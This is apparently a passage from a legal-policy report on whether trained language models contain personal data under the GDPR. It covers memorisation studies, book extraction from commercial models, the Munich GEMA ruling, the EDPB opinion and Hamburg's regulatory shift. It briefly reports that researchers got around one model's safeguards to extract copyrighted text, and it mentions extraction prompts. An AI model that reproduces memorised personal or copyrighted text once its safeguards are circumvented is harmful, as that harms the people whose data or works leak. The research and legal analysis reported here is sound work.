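Telling the explanations apart usually requires the training data. Checking whether an answer is true is not enough, because a model may guess correctly or accurately copy a false source. If a model writes that Mia Müller has lied, it may have invented the accusation or memorised it from a forum post, and researchers would need to find the post to know which. Without the data, they can measure the probability the model assigns to each token, which tends to be unusually high in memorised text. This method is useful but unreliable in individual cases. In the GPT-2 study, a third of the candidates chosen this way were memorised, or two thirds with the best variant.

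### Whole books

Experiments with books test the claim that training keeps only general patterns, though they provide no direct evidence about personal data. Cooper and colleagues examined 200 books and 14 models with published weights. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely, and the researchers got a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by prompting the model with the book's first few words.

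Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the Harry Potter novel without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96%, but only after the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most attempts with other books yielded 10% or less. All four models have since had successors, so these percentages can't be applied to current products. The results do show that a model can keep a long text almost word for word, and that a user can sometimes obtain it just by asking.

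### What countermeasures achieve

Removing duplicates from the training data has so far had modest results, although repetition drives memorisation. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia trained with and without deduplication and estimated nearly the same number of extractable passages for both, about 6.76 million in the larger model. They attribute this to the coarse method of deduplication. A program that removes duplicate documents would also miss a signature repeated under a thousand different e-mails. Finer deduplication could do more, because the most frequent fifth of the Enron addresses accounted for 83% of those recovered.

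Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering personal details out before training, but their own results show how hard this is. Their detector flagged about 1.28 million strings in Pythia's training data as US phone numbers, and they estimate that only 278,000 were real. Such a filter matches the format of a number or an address, so it would miss a sentence like "Mia Müller has lied".

Refusal training and output filters act later and can prevent many disclosures, as when GPT-4.1 refused to continue the novel. But the ChatGPT attack exposed memorised text that the usual tests had missed.

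Unlearning aims to remove particular information from a finished model. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) proposes changing the parameters to counter the memorisation of personal data. This could one day answer HmbBfDI's objection that nobody can adjust the parameters selectively without endangering the whole model. But a successful edit has to work however the model is asked for the information, and the edit by Nolte and colleagues did not.

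### Song lyrics in court

The Munich Regional Court has since had to decide whether a model contains its training text (*GEMA v OpenAI*, LG München I, 42 O 14139/24, 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*). GEMA, which manages the rights of German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on them. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and got back clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics.

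OpenAI argued that users could provoke such outputs, and showed that a riddle of 13 questions could make its chatbot assemble four lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this contrived example made GEMA's case more plausible, because GEMA had not needed such elaborate prompts. They ruled that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, and that the model's parameters contained them in reproducible form. It did not matter to them that nobody could locate a separate record of each song, or whether the lyrics were described as stored or as learned patterns. They compared the model to an MP3 file and to a type of JPEG that spreads a picture's information across the file.

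The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, confirms that the appeal was still open on 31 July 2026. On that day the same regional court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, and that ruling can be appealed too.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal information service of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights were purely the product of learned patterns. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The two courts applied different laws to different models, and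 a model may well memorise a famous song without memorising a given photograph.

Neither judgment settles the question under the GDPR. For copyright, the Munich court asked whether the model fixed the lyrics in a form that someone could make perceptible, and held that difficulty in doing so was no defence. Difficulty can be a defence in data protection law, because only reasonably likely means of identification count. The lyrics were also long texts that many websites repeat, unlike most private people's details. The GDPR is broader in another respect, because personal data include a bare fact in any wording, whereas copyright protects the wording of a text. GEMA's claim based on personality rights concerned the false attribution of altered lyrics to their writers, and the court dismissed it, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) notes. The factual finding that a text can be in a model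 without having its own entry does carry over to data protection, and it contradicts the inference HmbBfDI drew from the missing entry for Mia Müller.

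## What did other regulators decide, and what does Hamburg hold now?

Other data protection authorities were divided on whether models contain personal data. The Danish authority's 2023 guidance was in line with the Hamburg theses. The authority of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, said in its own discussion paper that a model may contain personal data. A company with offices in Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg could therefore get different answers about the same model.

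On 4 September 2024, seven weeks after the Hamburg paper appeared, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position. HmbBfDI regards this request as a continuation of the debate it had started, and it helped draft the reply. That reply, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), followed on 17 December. Courts can disagree with the opinion, but the EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of it. If an authority does not follow it, Article 65 of the GDPR allows another authority concerned, or the European Commission, to refer the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision.

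### When a model counts as anonymous

The Irish authority's first question, which was close to the first Hamburg thesis, was whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no. It said some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it. Authorities have to assess every other model trained on personal data case by case.

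The EDPB agrees with HmbBfDI that a model usually contains no separate records about people, but concludes that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. It also counts inaccurate data that someone can extract from the model as personal data. If Mia Müller's data were in the training set, a false statement about her could therefore be her personal data, even if the model assembled it from many fragments.

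For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from it, with little or no use of its normal interface, must be insignificant. So must the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not. Both conditions concern only people whose data the developer used for training.

The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, which HmbBfDI had also relied on, but the EDPB applies it more strictly. Its test covers the targeted attacks that HmbBfDI had discussed, as well as accidental disclosure, which takes no effort, and use by people the developer never meant to have the model, such as someone with a leaked copy. The likelihood must also be insignificant "for any data subject". Read literally, this means a general-purpose model fails the test if it reliably gives even one politician's date of birth, as GPT-4o did with Trump's.

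The EDPB allows authorities to demand less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one open to an unknown number of people. That leaves some room for the relative approach the CJEU took nine months later in *EDPS v SRB*. But the EDPB also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, where output filters offer no protection.

### What a developer has to prove

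Under the Hamburg theses, a developer did not have to prove that a finished model was anonymous. The EDPB writes that asserting anonymity is not enough, and lists the evidence an authority might examine.

An authority can ask which sources the developer excluded from the training data, whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no one person's data can noticeably change the result. The developer's records should also include the ratio of training data to parameters. Experiments by Morris and colleagues show why this ratio matters.

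Other evidence comes from attacks on the finished model. The developer should try, for example, to make it repeat training text, or to work out from its behaviour whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If a model passes these tests, that shows only that it resists the attacks the developer tried. The records should state who carried out the tests, when and how. If the records do not show that the developer took effective measures, an authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without extracting anyone's data itself.

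The opinion is less helpful on where the threshold lies, because the EDPB gives no figure for an insignificant likelihood and calls its list neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Two authorities could therefore apply the opinion faithfully to the same model and still disagree.

### Models trained unlawfully

HmbBfDI's third thesis, that unlawful training does not affect the later use of a model, now applies only to anonymous models. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier violation does not affect that operation. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users then enter.

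The outcome is less certain if the model does contain personal data. When the developer goes on to use the model, an authority must decide in each case how far the missing legal basis affects this use. A developer that relies on legitimate interest must consider its earlier violation when it weighs that interest against those of the people concerned. How closely a company must check the origins of someone else's model depends on the risk. Filters and access limits count in the company's favour, particularly if it cannot get around them.

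The EDPB thus also rejects the opposite rule, under which unlawful training would make every later use unlawful. But it reminds authorities that they can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the training data. Where partial erasure is impossible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. Retraining may be a milder remedy.

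The opinion is less helpful on the second thesis, that individuals have no rights against the model. The EDPB notes that people can object to processing based on legitimate interest and can request the deletion of unlawfully processed data. Once the first thesis is rejected, there is no general reason to exempt a model from these rights. But the EDPB does not answer HmbBfDI's practical objection, because it does not explain how a developer could remove one person's data from billions of parameters. It only suggests, as a voluntary safeguard, that developers let people report memorised data and then try unlearning techniques.

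### How Hamburg changed its position

In its report for 2024, HmbBfDI already described the EDPB's standard for anonymity as one that models regularly fail to meet. If so, the GDPR regularly applies to the models themselves, which is nearly the opposite of the first Hamburg thesis.

Next came the dispute over Meta's AI training. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent order to stop Meta from using its adult users' public posts. The court heard HmbBfDI as an expert body on 22 May 2025. The authority said that Meta could in principle rely on a legitimate interest if it provided effective safeguards, including a right to object. It did not think that legitimate interest covered old posts. It later wrote that no Facebook user in 2015 could have guessed that their posts would train an AI model ten years later.

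According to Pesch, HmbBfDI expressly gave up its first thesis at this hearing. Her account rests on two people who were present, one from the plaintiff's side. The statement does not appear in the minutes or in HmbBfDI's own description of the hearing. Her account is plausible given what the authority had already written about the EDPB's standard. But the case did not require HmbBfDI to give up the thesis, because training a model on people's posts is processing whether or not the posts leave traces in the parameters.

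The court rejected the application on 23 May, following the Irish authority's assessment, which had appeared the day before the hearing. HmbBfDI then dropped its own urgent procedure after consulting the other German authorities, mainly to keep the assessment uniform across the EU. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig refused a similar application because it came too late, but indicated that it only partly agreed with the Cologne court on the legal basis.

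HmbBfDI remained unhappy with the outcome, writing that the urgent proceedings had given Meta's processing an illusory legitimacy and that the data of millions of users had "irrevocably" flowed into the model. This was a complaint about the proceedings, not a legal finding on the model's contents, but the wording fits poorly with the view that a model retains only patterns of language.

In its report for 2025, HmbBfDI wrote that the EDPB's opinion had replaced the theses, but it did not say that they were wrong. It kept their main practical idea, that the risks to people arise primarily in the AI system and not from the mere existence of a model. HmbBfDI reads the opinion to mean that every model trained on personal data needs similar safeguards against extraction, whoever trained it and whether or not the developer claims it is anonymous. It therefore concentrates its supervision on the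 safeguards in the system.

This reading works well for organisations that use a model inside a closed product. It fits published models less well, because the developer cannot control the systems other people build around them. It also gives little weight to the EDPB's instruction to consider direct access.

### LLMoin and other Hamburg cases

HmbBfDI's review of LLMoin, the Hamburg administration's chatbot, shows what the new position means in practice. The review began in 2023 with a pilot project that excluded personal data. In 2024 the city opened the chatbot to personal data with an ordinary need for protection. It still instructs staff not to use the chatbot with sensitive data, such as health information, or with data about criminal convictions or minors.

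HmbBfDI used the EDPB's opinion to assess how possibly unlawful training of the underlying model would affect the city's use of it. To do this, it examined the city's filters, standing instructions and denylist. The denylist can help only people who know about the chatbot and complain, and it does not remove whatever the model has memorised.

The review also covered logging. At HmbBfDI's urging, the Senate Chancellery, the city government's central office, now stores prompts and answers only after a technical error or with specific consent, and only for a limited time. A log of prompts is an ordinary collection of personal data, so it would have been a problem even under the Hamburg theses.

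HmbBfDI accepted the measures because LLMoin is only for internal use, which is in line with the EDPB's distinction between internal and public models. The same filters might not be enough for a chatbot open to everyone. The authority still criticised the standing instructions and the information given to citizens, but understood that the Chancellery was dealing with both. Other German states can rely on the results instead of repeating the basic review. In November 2025, HmbBfDI, facing a sharp rise in complaints, began to introduce LLMoin in its own office, at first without personal data in the prompts.

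The change is clearer in the case of ARGO-CL, a language model that the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf uses to draft summaries for doctors' letters. Its developers trained it on several million pseudonymised patient records. HmbBfDI accepted that the training and fine-tuning counted as scientific research. The authority still has to establish which measures protect patients against the extraction of their data, and it writes that such measures would be unnecessary only if the model proved to be anonymous. Under the theses, the hospital would have had no duties for the new weights.

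The authority was easier to satisfy about a video surveillance system that the Hamburg police want to train on footage from two public squares. It asked whether anyone could reconstruct the footage from the trained model. The Fraunhofer institute that develops the software replied that the model stores only abstract parameters and no images, and that the Hamburg footage is a very small part of the training data. HmbBfDI had no serious objections. The system is not a language model, but the institute's explanation closely resembles the reasoning of the Hamburg theses. That explanation may be correct, but HmbBfDI cites no extraction test to support it, and the EDPB asks for more than a developer's assurance.

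HmbBfDI also helped to write, and expressly supports, guidance that is hard to reconcile with its third thesis. The conference of German data protection authorities published the guidance in October 2025. It covers systems that look up passages in an organisation's documents and add them to the model's prompt. The authorities see advantages in this method because an organisation can correct or delete the documents, but they add that a model trained on an unclear legal basis remains problematic inside such a system.

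### European rules since the opinion

The French authority, the CNIL, published guidance on the status of AI models in July 2025. It too expects developers to analyse whether their models have memorised personal data and to document the result. It gives more weight than the EDPB does to strong filters around a model as a way to avoid processing personal data. In Germany, Pesch and Bitkom submitted the opposing replies to the federal commissioner's consultation of the same year.

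The EU's AI Act does not settle whether a model contains personal data, even though it distinguishes models from systems as HmbBfDI does. As the EDPB notes, the Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of certain systems, but leaves the GDPR in force.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. The EDPB says an authority may take this declaration into account but need not accept it as proof. In a 2025 discussion paper, *The Bridge Blueprint*, HmbBfDI and the Schleswig-Holstein authority argued that complying with the AI Act largely helps to fulfil GDPR duties. That may save organisations some duplicate work, but they still have to find out whether the GDPR applies to their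 model.

A change to the GDPR itself could matter more. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have made the definition of personal data explicitly relative, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify anyone from it, even if others could. This would have helped a company that accesses a model only through a restricted tool. According to a Council of the EU paper, another amendment, Article 88c, concerned legitimate interest as a basis for using personal data to develop and operate AI systems.

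The member states rejected the proposed new definition of personal data early on. In April 2026 they also opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They later reversed their position on AI. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It also allows AI training with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

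How much the AI provision would permit is disputed. The campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, argues in *AI*, a statement of 23 October, that it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. The group points out that the text's safeguards, including the right to object, already apply under the GDPR. That criticism is fair, but a right to object still limits what a company can do. The group also says that Germany supported the text, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia.

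The Commission's proposal covered the operation of AI systems as well as their development. If the final law does the same, an organisation whose model contains personal data will find it easier to show a legal basis for using the model. That would remove much of the practical reason for the Hamburg theses. It would not change what the model contains, and people would keep their rights of access and erasure.

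HmbBfDI criticizes the Omnibus. It thinks special permissions for AI belong in the AI Act and not in the GDPR, which is meant to apply to every technology alike. It also thinks redefining personal data is too fundamental a change for a package intended to reduce bureaucracy.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the part of the package that amends the AI Act on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The GDPR amendments are further behind. The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating them only once the Parliament has agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. As of December 2026, the definition of personal data has not changed since the Hamburg authority published its theses.
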